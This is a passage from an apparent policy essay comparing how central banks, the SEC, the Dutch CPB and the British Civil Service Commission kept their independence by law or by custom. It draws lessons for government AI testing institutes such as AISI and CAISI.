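Drechsel tried to measure the damage from political pressure on the Fed. He went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Many contacts are innocent, since a president may ask for advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model to look for times when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up by more than the recent state of the economy would predict. The model also assumed that political pressure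 was the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971.

He estimates that six months of pressure at half the level Nixon applied raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. He finds little sign that it increases output or reduces unemployment. The public seems to notice the pressure, since expected inflation rises more than after an ordinary interest rate cut. These findings fit the theory of time inconsistency.

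The estimate assumes that Nixon's pressure worked in 1971, which Abrams leaves open. The model also assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so its results are evidence only of how large and lasting the rise is. The system of fixed exchange rates was also breaking down in 1971, but when Drechsel modelled a general inflationary shock in that year, prices rose only briefly. When he added President Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, the results were similar to the main estimate.

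### Canada: one governor resigns and the next sets conditions

Canadian law protected the governor of the Bank of Canada but did not assign responsibility for monetary policy. James Coyne, the governor from 1955 to 1961, had a seven-year term and held office "during good behaviour", a standard that otherwise applied mostly to senior judges. According to a newspaper report from the time, preserved by Ontario Community Newspapers, he could veto his own board, and the cabinet could overturn the veto. But no provision let the government tell the Bank what interest rates should be. This suited finance ministers, who could blame the Bank for high rates.

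By 1961 John Diefenbaker's Conservative government wanted to expand the economy, but James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was keeping money tight. On 30 May the government asked him to resign, and he refused. Ministers couldn't give him an order or dismiss him for disagreeing with them, so they tried to remove him through legislation. Their bill, quoted in full in The Daily Beast's *James Coyne, Rest in Peace*, was a single sentence declaring the office of governor vacant as soon as the act came into force. They also attacked him over a $13,000 increase in his pension that the Bank's board had approved. The historian Daniel Macfarlane writes in *The Value of a "Coyne"* that personal animosity clouded judgement on both sides.

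The bill passed the Commons, where the government had won the largest majority in Canadian history three years earlier. It also needed the approval of the Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority. Senators gave Coyne a public hearing, at which he said the bill raised two questions: when a governor should resign, and what conduct could justify removing one. His opening remarks survive as *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada* (1961). The Senate rejected the bill on 13 July, and Coyne, having cleared his name, resigned the same day.

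Secure tenure and a second chamber hostile to the government together prevented Coyne's dismissal but could not keep him in office. His policy may also have deserved some of the criticism. The economist Pierre Siklos (2010), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, reconstructed the figures available at the time and concluded that the case against Coyne was "not proven", although policy had briefly been too tight.

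The government then needed a governor whom banks and investors would respect. It turned to Louis Rasminsky, a senior official at the Bank, who set conditions for accepting. In ordinary times the Bank would be responsible for monetary policy. If the government disapproved of that policy, it would have the right and the duty to direct the Bank to change it, and would then be responsible for the result. A governor who could not carry out such a direction in good conscience should resign. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, agreed, and they made their understanding public in August 1961.

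Rasminsky had a strong bargaining position because the government could hardly risk losing a second governor so soon. His conditions made his possible resignation a lasting restraint on ministers, since any minister who issued a direction would probably have to explain in public why the governor had left.

Parliament put the arrangement into law in 1967 as an override clause. The finance minister can give the Bank a written directive after consulting the governor and obtaining cabinet approval. The directive must be specific, cover a stated period and be published at once. No minister has issued one. Rasminsky stayed until 1973, according to the list of governors in Nankivell (2010), *By All Accounts*, so the understanding was not in any statute for about half of his time in office. Informal arrangements have remained important since then. The Fraser Institute's *The Ebb and Flow of Bank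 of Canada Independence* describes agreements, personal dealings and individual values as vital to relations between the government and the Bank.

Inflation has recently strained this understanding, which had lasted more than fifty years and seemed secure. Within months of a rise in prices, it lost the support of a leading politician. In May 2022 Pierre Poilievre, then a candidate to lead the Conservatives, said he would fire the governor if he became prime minister, according to Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability*. The leader of the left-wing New Democrats criticised the Bank for the opposite reason, that it was fighting inflation too hard. In September 2023 three provincial premiers, each from a different party, wrote to the Bank. Poilievre lost the 2025 election, so we don't know whether he would have tried to keep his promise.

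### Australia: an agreement that each government renews

Australia's central bank became independent in practice after the law had already given the government power to override it. Under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959, the Treasurer (the finance minister) and the Reserve Bank's board must first try to settle any disagreement. If they fail, the government can impose its own policy, but it must take responsibility for the decision and present the board's objections to Parliament. Kirchner (2015) quotes an official description of the procedure as "politically demanding", and no government has used it.

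Kirchner argues that the leaders of the Reserve Bank of Australia have always been highly independent in practice, because dismissing a respected governor would harm the government and lead investors to sell Australian assets. Practice in the early 1990s was more mixed. When the governor, Bernie Fraser, announced a cut in interest rates in July 1992, he wrote that it followed a board meeting and "consultations with the Treasurer" (*Statement by the Governor, Mr Bernie Fraser* (1992)). An outsider reading that sentence could not tell whether the Treasurer had only been consulted or had made the decision.

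On 14 August 1996 Australia's new Treasurer, Peter Costello, and the incoming governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, Ian Macfarlane, signed a public agreement, the *Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (1996). The government acknowledged the Bank's independence and endorsed its aim of keeping underlying inflation between 2% and 3% on average. The governor agreed to report twice a year and to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Although the 1959 Act did not change, the Bank wrote in its annual report that the agreement removed "any remaining ambiguity" about the Bank's relationship with the government (*Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (1997)).

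The two sides have renewed the agreement several times since. The text stayed substantially the same when a new governor took over in 2006 (Costello, 2006, *Third Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy*). A Labor government signed its own version after winning power in 2007, and the conservative coalition signed another after returning in 2013. Each new government could have withdrawn from the agreement, but a refusal to sign would have been conspicuous. An unwritten convention has no comparable moment when politicians must say whether they still accept it.

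A dispute over section 11 began in 2023, when an independent review of the Bank recommended repealing the override power and the government introduced a bill to do so. Supporters of repeal argued that a bank is not fully independent while a minister can overrule it. Opponents, who included former treasurers and governors, replied that an elected government must have the last word in a crisis, and that a power set out openly in law was safer than one improvised at the time. In 2024 the Greens, a left-wing party whose votes the government needed in the Senate, called on the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, to use the power to cut interest rates, but he refused. Parliament passed other reforms to the Bank that November and kept the override.

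The episode supports both fixing independence in law and relying on political consensus. The Greens' demand showed that parties can campaign for a government to use a legal power to overrule the central bank. But Chalmers refused when high interest rates were hurting his government, which is better evidence that the convention works than several years without such a demand would have been.

### Britain: announced in May 1997, enacted in 1998

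The Bank of England Act 1946 let the Treasury give the Bank directions, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer set interest rates after hearing the governor's advice. In 1994 the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, began to publish the minutes of his monthly meetings with the governor. *The Threadneedle Street stitchup*, a column in the Independent that year, claimed that this already gave the Bank a form of independence, because investors would punish a Chancellor who cut rates against the governor's advice. Even with the minutes published, Clarke refused to raise rates in May 1995 when the governor, Eddie George, advised it.

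On 6 May 1997, less than a week after Labour won the election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank would set interest rates itself. He gave his reasons in a letter to George, published by the Debt Management Office as *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997), which repeated Labour's manifesto promise to free these decisions from "short-term political manipulation". George wished the Bank's directors "a happy Independence Day" at a meeting the next day, according to the Bank of England's minutes, *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1997). The government kept control of the inflation target, so the Bank gained instrument independence but not goal independence.

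The Bank made its first independent change to interest rates at a meeting on 5–6 June 1997, as Peter Rodgers recorded in *Changes at the Bank of England*. The 1946 Act was still in force, and it did not allow for the second deputy governor that Brown's plan required. The Bank of England Act 1998 did not take effect until June 1998, so for about a year the Treasury had the legal power to overrule the Bank on interest rates but chose not to use it.

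Investors reacted at once. Coyle and Cicutti reported in The Independent the next day that share prices had reached a record and that the extra interest the British government paid to borrow had fallen by almost half a percentage point. The yield on ten-year gilts (British government bonds) fell by 0.61 percentage points over the quarter, to 7.09%. Some of that fall may have had other causes, but the Bank of England's *Monetary operations* (1997) records that longer-term yields and expected inflation fell sharply after Brown's announcement. The government sold £8.6 billion of gilts that quarter, and a yield half a percentage point lower saves about £43 million a year on that amount.

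The fall in yields shows that investors valued independence, but it is weak evidence for relying on convention. Brown promised a law when he made his announcement, and his party had a majority of 179 in the Commons, so investors could be nearly certain that Parliament would pass it, and they priced it in a year early. Australia's agreement is better evidence because it did not depend on any coming change to the central bank's legal powers.

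Political consensus came later still. Some Labour members were uneasy, and in the Commons debate that November one of them asked what the government could do if the Bank achieved stable prices but created unemployment (UK Parliament, *Bank of England Bill*). The Conservatives opposed the change, but by the end of the decade they were reviewing their position. Francis Maude, their economic spokesman, considered going further than Labour by giving the outside members of the rate-setting committee much longer terms (The Independent, *Tory rethink on free Bank of England*). His successor, Michael Portillo, accepted the Bank's independence in February 2000. A member of the party's review complained that he did so before the review had finished (Times Higher Education, *Don's diary*).

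In Britain, the law came nearly two years before the consensus, which gave the Conservative opposition time to see the new system work. By the time the party changed its mind, inflation was low and the system was familiar, so a promise to reverse it would have alarmed investors for little gain.

*The road to 1997*, a thesis on the decision, concludes that the reform also strengthened Brown's department, the Treasury, and weakened the Bank's traditional hierarchy. The Bank lost its supervision of commercial banks and its management of government debt in the same reforms. A minister is more likely to give up a power when she gains others in the same package.

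### What the override clauses do

Australia, Canada and Britain all let a government overrule the central bank by law, and none of the three has done so.

| Country | Who can overrule the bank | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, since 1959 | The government, on the Treasurer's recommendation | An attempt to agree first; both sides' reasons go to Parliament |
| Canada, since 1967 | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | Consultation with the governor; a specific written directive for a stated period, published at once |
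| Britain, since 1998 | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | Extreme economic circumstances; the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it |
| United States | Nobody in the executive | Congress can change the law |

A governor who faces private pressure under one of these clauses can reply that the minister is free to put the request in writing and publish it. Burns could not give Nixon that reply, because American law contains no such formal procedure. He could still have refused, so the lack of a clause is not to blame for what he did. But a clause makes refusal easier for an official inclined to refuse, since he can point to the minister's lawful alternative without claiming that the bank should always prevail.

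Lohmann's model implies that an unused override clause is little evidence of a central bank's actual independence. Canadian ministers may have issued no directive in sixty years because they respected the Bank, or because its governors kept to policies they expected ministers to accept. The British clause is the hardest to use, so a determined government may rely on appointments instead.

### Which of these supports does an AI body have?

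Bond investors immediately rewarded Brown for giving up control of interest rates, and they would have punished him just as quickly for taking it back. No comparable group rewards a government for leaving an AI institute independent or punishes it for interfering. Investors in AI companies might even welcome the suppression of an awkward finding, at least until an accident happened. Insurers could one day exert the same pressure as bondholders if they based their premiums on an institute's results.

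The Fed also had leverage over the Treasury, because it could raise its discount rate and stop buying bonds, leaving the Treasury to deal with the consequences. AISI and CAISI have no power over a model's release, so neither can force a government to negotiate in this way. The closest they could come is to publish a finding against a minister's wishes. Eccles did something similar in 1951 when he released the record of a meeting. But an AI tester's material may include company secrets or instructions for an attack, which makes unauthorised publication harder to defend and easier to punish.

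Heads of AI institutes could probably find better-paid work within days, so ministers would have reason to believe a threat to resign. But ministers might not mind losing them. Rasminsky's threat had force because the government had just been through one public fight with a governor and investors were watching the next. When the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, it showed little fear of losing a director. A resignation can also give a hostile government the vacancy it wanted.

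Of the conditions, AISI comes closest to meeting that of support in the legislature, since both main British parties have kept the institute. But the politicians who mattered in 1951 and 1961 were willing to obstruct a sitting government. Douglas opposed a president of his own party, and the Canadian Senate could block a bill outright. The House of Lords can usually only delay a bill, and a minister could redirect AISI without one. Some members of Congress have proposed laws in CAISI's favour. To protect it as Douglas protected the Fed, some of them would have to side with a small testing centre against the president during a dispute.

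An AI body could most easily copy the practice of publishing an agreement when its head is appointed. Rasminsky and Macfarlane each obtained such an agreement before or as they took office, when a government most needed a respected candidate to accept. A future director of AISI could ask for a signed letter stating who chooses the tests, when the results come out and how a minister may overrule either decision. The letter would need no legislation, and each new government or director could renew it in public. It would need a substitute for Australia's inflation target, such as a list of the dangers the institute will test for each year, so that outsiders could ask why one had been dropped.

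## What sustained other public bodies whose independence was only a custom?

Central banks could count on bond investors to punish a government that interfered with them. Few other public bodies have such defenders, yet some stayed independent of politicians for decades with little or no legal protection. They include the American stock market regulator, a Dutch forecasting bureau, the British Civil Service Commission and two American government departments of a century ago.

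### A regulator that lawyers believed the law protected

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets. It has five commissioners with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 does not require a president to have a reason for dismissing them. The Supreme Court held in 1897 that a fixed term only limits how long an official may serve, so the president can dismiss the official sooner unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

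For decades, however, presidents, judges and lawyers behaved as though the SEC's commissioners had for-cause protection. In 2010 the Supreme Court even decided a case on that basis because both sides had agreed to it, although litigants can't normally settle what the law is by agreement. In *Conventions of Agency Independence*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2013) tries to explain this behaviour and cites a count of at least thirteen agencies that people regarded as independent even though their heads had no such protection.

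According to Vermeule, people feel obliged to follow a convention but not a habit. Presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but nobody would retaliate against a president who stopped, so the pardon is only a habit.

Politicians may feel obliged to follow a custom because they fear retaliation or the voters, or because they believe breaking it would be wrong. Sometimes nobody thinks of breaking it. Thomas Jefferson addressed Congress only in writing, and his successors did the same for over a century until Woodrow Wilson spoke in person. Vermeule admits that outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart, but thinks this matters little as long as politicians comply.

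Congress usually struggles to retaliate against a president because passing a law he opposes takes great effort. But a president who dismisses the chair of the Federal Reserve needs the Senate to approve a successor, so senators can punish him by delaying the confirmation or making the hearings painful. Vermeule makes this argument about the Federal Reserve, but the Senate must also approve SEC commissioners.

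Ridicule can also enforce a convention. During the 2008 presidential campaign, John McCain said he would fire the SEC's chair, and commentators mocked him for not knowing the law. McCain was right under Vermeule's reading of the statute, but the mockery still strengthened the convention.

Two US presidents faced political backlash after lawful dismissals. In 1983 Ronald Reagan fired three members of the US Commission on Civil Rights, who had no legal protection from removal. He couldn't get their replacements confirmed, and eventually accepted a law that barred firing members without cause and let Congress appoint half of them. In 2006 George W. Bush dismissed seven federal prosecutors midway through his term, and the scandal forced his attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, to resign the following year.

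The National Labor Relations Board rules on disputes between employers and unions. Its statute allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but its members vote fairly reliably with the party that appointed them. Vermeule thinks one reason is that many of the board's decisions help one side at the other's expense, so both sides fight hard over appointments. The SEC, by contrast, regulates many kinds of business, and a firm often can't predict whether it will gain or lose from the next decision, so firms have less reason to want a partisan commission.

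In February 2025 President Trump openly rejected the convention that presidents should leave independent agencies alone. In his executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), he complained that earlier administrations had let these "so-called" independent agencies operate with minimal presidential supervision. In Vermeule's terms, he treated earlier presidents' restraint as a habit that a president was free to drop.

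The order required the agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. It let the budget director block their spending on particular activities where the law permitted, and it made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy was exempt, but its supervision of banks was not. The president could do all this without dismissing anyone. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, he can also remove an agency head who refuses the review (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated*, 2026).

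Some experts doubted that the ruling would change much in practice, because many agencies' statutes still require political balance (L.A. Times, *For crucial federal agencies, the veneer of independence is stripped away*, 2026). The SEC's requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the law limits the president's party to three seats but does not make him fill the other two. By July 2026 all three remaining commissioners were Republicans (Supple, *Low Tide At The SEC*, 2026). The White House said that it had asked Senate Democrats to suggest candidates and had received no names. One of the three commissioners resigned in October, leaving two (Mondaq, *The SEC's One-Commissioner Quorum Rule Raises A Larger Question*, 2026).

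On 12 November the president nominated a Democrat, Kristin Johnson, and a Republican, Steven Levine, to the SEC. Johnson and a nominee to the commodities regulator were the first Democrats he had chosen for either body in his second term. Legal 500's *Trump’s New Bipartisan SEC And CFTC Nominees* (2026) notes that the midterm elections had just given Democrats control of Congress from January. On 1 December a Senate committee approved both SEC nominees by 24 votes to 0, but the full Senate had yet to vote, according to The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump’s SEC nominees Johnson and Levine* (2026).

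The timing fits Vermeule's account, since a president who will soon need an opposition Senate to confirm his own candidates has a reason to share the seats. But the timing is weak evidence, because the nominations may also have been a response to lawmakers' year of complaints about the vacancies and to the trouble a two-member commission had handling its work. The nominations also do not restore the older convention against directing the commission's decisions.

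### The Dutch bureau that costs its opponents' promises

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, or CPB, is part of the Dutch economics ministry. The economist Jan Tinbergen founded it in 1945, and it has had a legal basis since 1947. It produces the forecast behind the government's annual budget, so ministers have a reason to want an optimistic one.

The CPB has also analysed parties' election programmes since 1986, when it began with Labour, the Christian Democrats and the VVD, a liberal party. It projects the economy and public finances under existing policies, then estimates how each party's proposals would change that projection. Because it applies the same methods to every party, voters can compare proposals that the parties would otherwise have costed themselves, each using assumptions that suited it.

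This practice gives rival politicians a reason to protect the bureau. An opposition party can tell voters that its plans add up if its figures have passed a check inside the government's own ministry. If ministers interfered with the results, their own party's figures would lose credibility too, and after the next election their rivals might control the ministry. CPB (2009) also lists employers' organisations, unions and the press among the bureau's clients, along with parties inside and outside the governing coalition.

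To keep these clients, the CPB will estimate the effects of any proposal but won't recommend one. A CPB speaker told the Joint Vienna Institute that this restriction was meant to preserve the bureau's impartiality.

In 2012, the government issued a written protocol, 26 years after the first analysis of election programmes. Under the protocol, ministers may not instruct the bureau on its research methods or the content of its reports, according to CPB's *How we operate*. They may still ask for research, but the bureau can widen or narrow their questions. Its director serves for seven years, chooses the scientific staff, and decides the annual work plan after consulting the cabinet. The protocol also covers the national bureaus for environmental and social research, according to the notes in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2012).

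The protocol is more precise than most promises of independence because it gives the cabinet a say in the choice of topics but not in the findings. But the executive issued it as an instruction to itself, so a later government could withdraw it without asking parliament. A CPB presentation listed the protocol with two laws, from 1947 and 2013, under the heading "Legal basis relevant; reputation crucial".

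*The world's oldest fiscal watchdog* (Bos and Teulings, 2012) also credits the bureau with a reputation for independence and quality, but Teulings was the bureau's director at the time, so he was partly judging his own work. The parties' behaviour is better evidence, because they submit their programmes voluntarily and any party that expected biased treatment could decline.

A dispute at another Dutch research body, the justice ministry's WODC, shows how hard it is to separate the protocol's effect from the effect of having many clients. After allegations that officials had tried to influence the WODC's work, the CPB re-examined its own independence in a memo. CPB (2018) warned about pressure from politicians and ministries, and from managers who press researchers to deliver work they don't believe in. The protocol did not cover the WODC, which may help explain the trouble there. But the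 WODC also worked mainly for one ministry, and no opposition parties relied on its results, so a lack of defenders may have contributed as much as the lack of rules.

### The British Civil Service Commission, 1855 to 2010

In 1854 two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, recommended that Britain fill government jobs by open competition instead of patronage. They wanted a statute because they expected "long usage and powerful interests" to resist, according to Civil Service World's *Northcote-Trevelyan and the journey to a 'permanent, professional and impartial civil service'*. Most of the cabinet and the civil service did oppose the plan, and according to PoliticsHome (2024), this reduced it to an Order in Council that only created an independent commission. Ministers make such orders in the monarch's name, and this one did not need a vote in Parliament.

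The new Civil Service Commission examined candidates and issued certificates to those who qualified. From 1859, officials could not receive a pension without a certificate. A minister could no longer offer an unqualified friend a job with a pension, so the friend had his own reason to want the commission's approval. The Chancellor, Robert Lowe, later pushed through an order that extended open competition.

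For about 150 years no government took up the recommendation for a statute. Each party had some reason to respect the commission without one, because it would inherit the officials recruited under its rivals and did not want those rivals to fill the service with supporters. Ministers also had a reason to avoid a statute, because they could change the rules without going through Parliament as long as the rules rested on royal prerogative (the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name).

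In 1997, Tony Blair's government used an Order in Council to let up to three political advisers in the Prime Minister's office give instructions to civil servants. Two advisers received that power. The order didn't affect the commission, but it showed how easily a new government could alter the boundary between politicians and officials. Gordon Brown revoked the order when he became Prime Minister in June 2007.

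By then the pressure for a law had built up. A Commons committee published a draft bill in 2003, the government consulted on its own version in 2004, and in July 2007 it promised to legislate. The explanatory notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* (2010) attribute the decision to growing support, which a parliamentary committee called "overwhelming". The Act made the commission a legal person and defined its role in appointments. Parliament acted because a law had become uncontroversial, and neither the notes nor the history points to an attack on the commission itself.

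Ryan's *The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* records that the Act became law just before Parliament dissolved for the 2010 election. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that won power brought the civil service provisions into force that November, even though Terry Moe's theory of agency design would suggest from the timing that Labour wanted to restrain its successor. The parties agreed on what the law protected, so neither side lost much by it.

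The commission's history supports relying on custom for a long time, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a law will soon follow, because the agreement that made a statute easy to pass in 2010 had long made one seem unnecessary.

### Carpenter on reputation and allies

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asked why some American agencies gained so much control over policy between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when it pursues its own plans and politicians who would have preferred something else accept them because opposing the agency would do them too much harm. Such an agency needs its own aims, the ability to carry them out, and a reputation among many different groups for doing so.

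The Post Office was an unlikely success, since politicians had long used local postmasterships to reward supporters. But career officials in its railway mail service and inspection force became known for delivering mail quickly and pursuing fraud and obscenity. In 1896 the department began trial deliveries to farms. Farmers who had travelled to town for their letters petitioned for more routes, and Congress made the service permanent in 1902. The department later won approval for a savings bank and a parcel service despite opposition from bankers and private delivery companies.

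By then, the department's supporters included farmers, moral reformers and merchants. They came from more than one party and often wanted different things, so a politician who attacked the department risked offending some of his own voters. No single group could control the department by threatening to withdraw its support.

The Department of Agriculture followed a similar path with its scientists. Harvey Wiley, its chief chemist, worked with women's clubs, doctors and state food officials in the campaign that led to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Gifford Pinchot, its chief forester, persuaded Congress in 1905 to move the national forests into his department. President Taft fired Pinchot in 1910 after Pinchot publicly attacked the Interior Secretary, but the reputation of the Forest Service he had built helped it keep the forests.

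The forests had come from the Department of the Interior, which never achieved comparable autonomy. Land fraud had damaged its reputation, and its bureaus worked poorly together. Its best hope for autonomy was the Reclamation Service, whose engineers built irrigation dams in the West from 1902. They had technical skill, but their projects cost more than expected and many settlers couldn't repay what they owed. The farmers who should have defended the service complained to Congress instead, and in 1914 Congress took control of its project spending.

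Carpenter compares only a few agencies, and success and reputation reinforce each other, so it is hard to tell which came first. Autonomy also does not guarantee good policy. For example, the Post Office's campaign against obscenity also kept information about contraception out of the mail.

### How a young AI body compares

These histories share four conditions: visible competence, support from several groups, usefulness to the opposition, and time. They can't prove that these conditions are enough to sustain independence, because bodies that lost it early leave less for historians to study. Still, the conditions indicate where an AI institute that depends on custom is weakest.

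Competence helped most when people outside government could see it. Farmers knew whether the mail had come, and anyone can compare a CPB forecast with what happened to the economy. An AI institute's greatest success might be an attack that never happened because a developer fixed a weakness in time. The institute often can't describe the weakness without helping attackers, and outsiders can't know whether the attack would have happened. The institute could show some of its competence by publishing forecasts of what new models will be able to do, then reporting how many were right. But people might remember one dangerous ability missed in testing much more than a long list of accurate forecasts.

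AISI and CAISI work mainly with ministers, security agencies and AI developers, who have expertise and influence but may sometimes want a finding kept quiet. Hospitals, banks, insurers and unions would have different reasons to defend the institutes if they used the results to decide which systems to buy, insure or accept at work. The variety of allies matters as well as the number. If AI policy became a fight between developers and campaigners for stricter rules, each side would try to control appointments, and an institute might come to resemble the National Labor Relations Board. If companies that use AI also relied on the tests, more people would want accurate results without knowing in advance whom those results would favour.

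The opposition has less reason to value AISI than Dutch opposition parties have to value the CPB. AISI's directors brief the Prime Minister, and its letter on growing risks became public because he asked for it. Ministers could let opposition parties and parliamentary committees request technical assessments on the same terms as the government. For example, a party proposing a limit on some kind of model could ask which existing models the limit would cover and how easily a developer could evade it. A party that had used such answers in its campaigns would find it awkward to dismiss the institute as partisan once in office.

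The CPB's refusal to recommend policies would be harder to copy. An institute that only tests models can report that one helps with cyberattacks and let ministers decide whether it can be released. A regulator with power over releases has to make that decision itself, and will anger someone whichever way it decides. Independence by custom therefore suits a testing institute better than it suits a regulator, though even a testing institute makes judgements when it chooses which dangers to look for.

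Of these conditions, an AI body has the least control over its age. The Civil Service Commission worked for 155 years before it had its own statute, while AISI is three years old. Age alone also does not protect independence, since the SEC was about 90 years old when President Trump ordered it to accept White House supervision. An AI institute could also face its hardest dispute, over a model worth a great deal to the government, before smaller disputes have tested whether ministers will refrain from interfering.

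The commission's pension certificates suggest a way to gain support sooner. Four years after the commission was created, officials already needed its approval for their own pensions. Ministers could similarly require government departments to buy only frontier models that AISI has tested. Developers would then need its tests to win public contracts, and departments would have a reason to object if ministers made those tests less reliable. Ministers could introduce this rule without a new act, but they could also cancel it without one, so it would need its users' support before a government wanted to end it.

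## Does independence written in law survive a government that wants it gone?

A statute is harder to cancel than a purchasing rule, but a determined government can still ignore it, get around it or have its majority repeal it. Researchers have tried to measure how much legal protection matters when politicians no longer want it. They have mostly studied central banks, because nearly every country has one and they can compare inflation across countries.

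### How to score a law

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) used sixteen questions to score central bank laws for independence, from 0 to 1, in up to 72 countries across four decades. Questions about the governor's appointment, dismissal and term carry 20% of the weight. Those about who makes policy and who wins a dispute carry 15%, and those about the bank's stated objectives carry another 15%. Limits on the bank's lending to the government carry the remaining half.

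Suppose a law gives the governor a five-year term (0.5), lets one minister choose her (0), allows her dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bars her from other government posts (1). These provisions average 0.58, which adds 0.12 to the bank's total after weighting. If parliament then let ministers dismiss her whenever they liked, the total would fall by only 0.04. An index of this kind therefore changes very little when the governor loses a protection that matters a great deal to her.

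A score for the law also doesn't measure whether anyone obeys it, so Cukierman and colleagues looked for signs of actual independence. They counted how often each country changed its governor, and they sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists, getting usable answers for 23 countries. The table shows some of their results, with inflation converted from the logarithms they published to ordinary annual rates.

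| Country | Legal score, 1980s | Changes of governor per year, 1950–89 | Average inflation, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 0.93 | 318% |
| Britain | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3% |

Turkish and American law scored almost the same on central bank independence, but Turkey replaced its governor about every two and a half years and the United States about every eight. Argentina's legal term was four years, but by convention the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. This convention cancelled the protection that the law provided, and governors lasted about 13 months on average.

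### Why turnover predicted inflation better than the law did

Industrial countries with stronger legal protection for central bank independence had lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues' estimate implies that a country with 7% inflation and Britain's legal score would have had about 4% with West Germany's score. In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but how often the central bank governor changed was a strong predictor. If a country that changed governors every four years had 10% inflation, an otherwise similar country that changed them every two years would be expected to have about 19%.

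Central bank laws leave gaps, which politicians fill according to custom or their own strength. Even where the wording is clear, practice may depart from it. The length of the governor's legal term explained only about 7% of the variation in actual turnover. A government that often picks a new governor has many chances to find an obedient one, and a governor who expects to leave within a year or two has little reason to start a policy that takes longer to work. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that officials in industrial countries may be more used to obeying the law.

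Turnover is a crude measure of independence, because a governor who does as he is told can keep his post for decades. Iceland changed its governor only once in 29 years but had the highest inflation of the industrial countries. High inflation can also get governors dismissed, so it may cause turnover rather than result from it. Cukierman and colleagues compared each decade with the one before and found that high turnover predicted later inflation and high inflation predicted later turnover.

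Their results are less helpful for AI bodies than they first appear. In the industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the link between law and inflation. The scores for the governor's position, policy-making and objectives added nothing detectable. A legislature setting up an AI institute would want to copy rules on appointments, dismissals and instructions, and has no use for a limit on lending. The protections for governors may still have helped, because laws that are strong in one respect are often strong in others, which makes the separate effects hard to measure. But the study doesn't prove that they did. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* gave American lawmakers a similar warning about such research, because the Federal Reserve already can't finance the government directly.

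### What later research confirmed

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies of central bank independence in a meta-regression, a statistical method for working out why published estimates differ. They found significant publication bias, which arises when studies that report an effect are more likely to be published, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. In another version of the paper, the result for the rich countries of the OECD depended on the measure of independence and the years covered.

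Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, pooled 282 estimates and found the same negative link between independence and inflation in formerly communist countries and elsewhere. The association is therefore fairly secure, but its cause is less certain. A public that hates inflation may demand both an independent central bank and low inflation, and would probably have got low inflation even without the independent bank.

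To separate the effects of law and political consensus, researchers need to know why countries change their laws. *The political economy of reforms in central bank design* (Romelli, 2018) uses an index that tracks the laws of 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and records each reform as it happens. Countries were more likely to strengthen their central bank's independence if they had already begun to do so, if their region had moved that way, or if they were under outside pressure, such as a loan programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that passes a law to satisfy a lender may not intend to follow it.

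Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, partly under pressure from the IMF. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) use this reform in *When Does Policy Reform Work* as their example of a law that changed nothing. President Robert Mugabe later had the bank create money to reward the army and his supporters, and hyperinflation followed.

### Reform under weak and strong political constraints

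Acemoglu and colleagues expected legal reform to work best in countries that place moderate limits on their politicians. Where nothing restrains a president, he can ignore the new law. Where voters, courts and legislatures already restrain him well, policy is probably tolerable and the law can improve little. Under moderate limits, politicians can still cause high inflation but cannot simply ignore a reform.

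They tested this on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, leaving out Africa and the former communist states. They used a standard index of limits on executive power to sort the countries into eight with weak constraints, 25 with medium and 19 with strong. Then they compared inflation before and after each country's main central bank reform, allowing for differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

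| Constraints on the executive | Long-run change in the inflation measure after reform | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.097 | 13% |
| Medium | −0.196 | 1% |
| Strong | −0.060 | 17% |

These estimates come from the 40 countries that reformed during the period. The inflation measure is the inflation rate divided by one plus the rate, which keeps a few hyperinflations from dominating the results. At the sample's average inflation of 58%, the medium group's result is equivalent to a fall of 49 percentage points. Some countries with extreme inflation pulled that average up, and the median was only 8%. A country with 8% inflation could not have had a fall that large.

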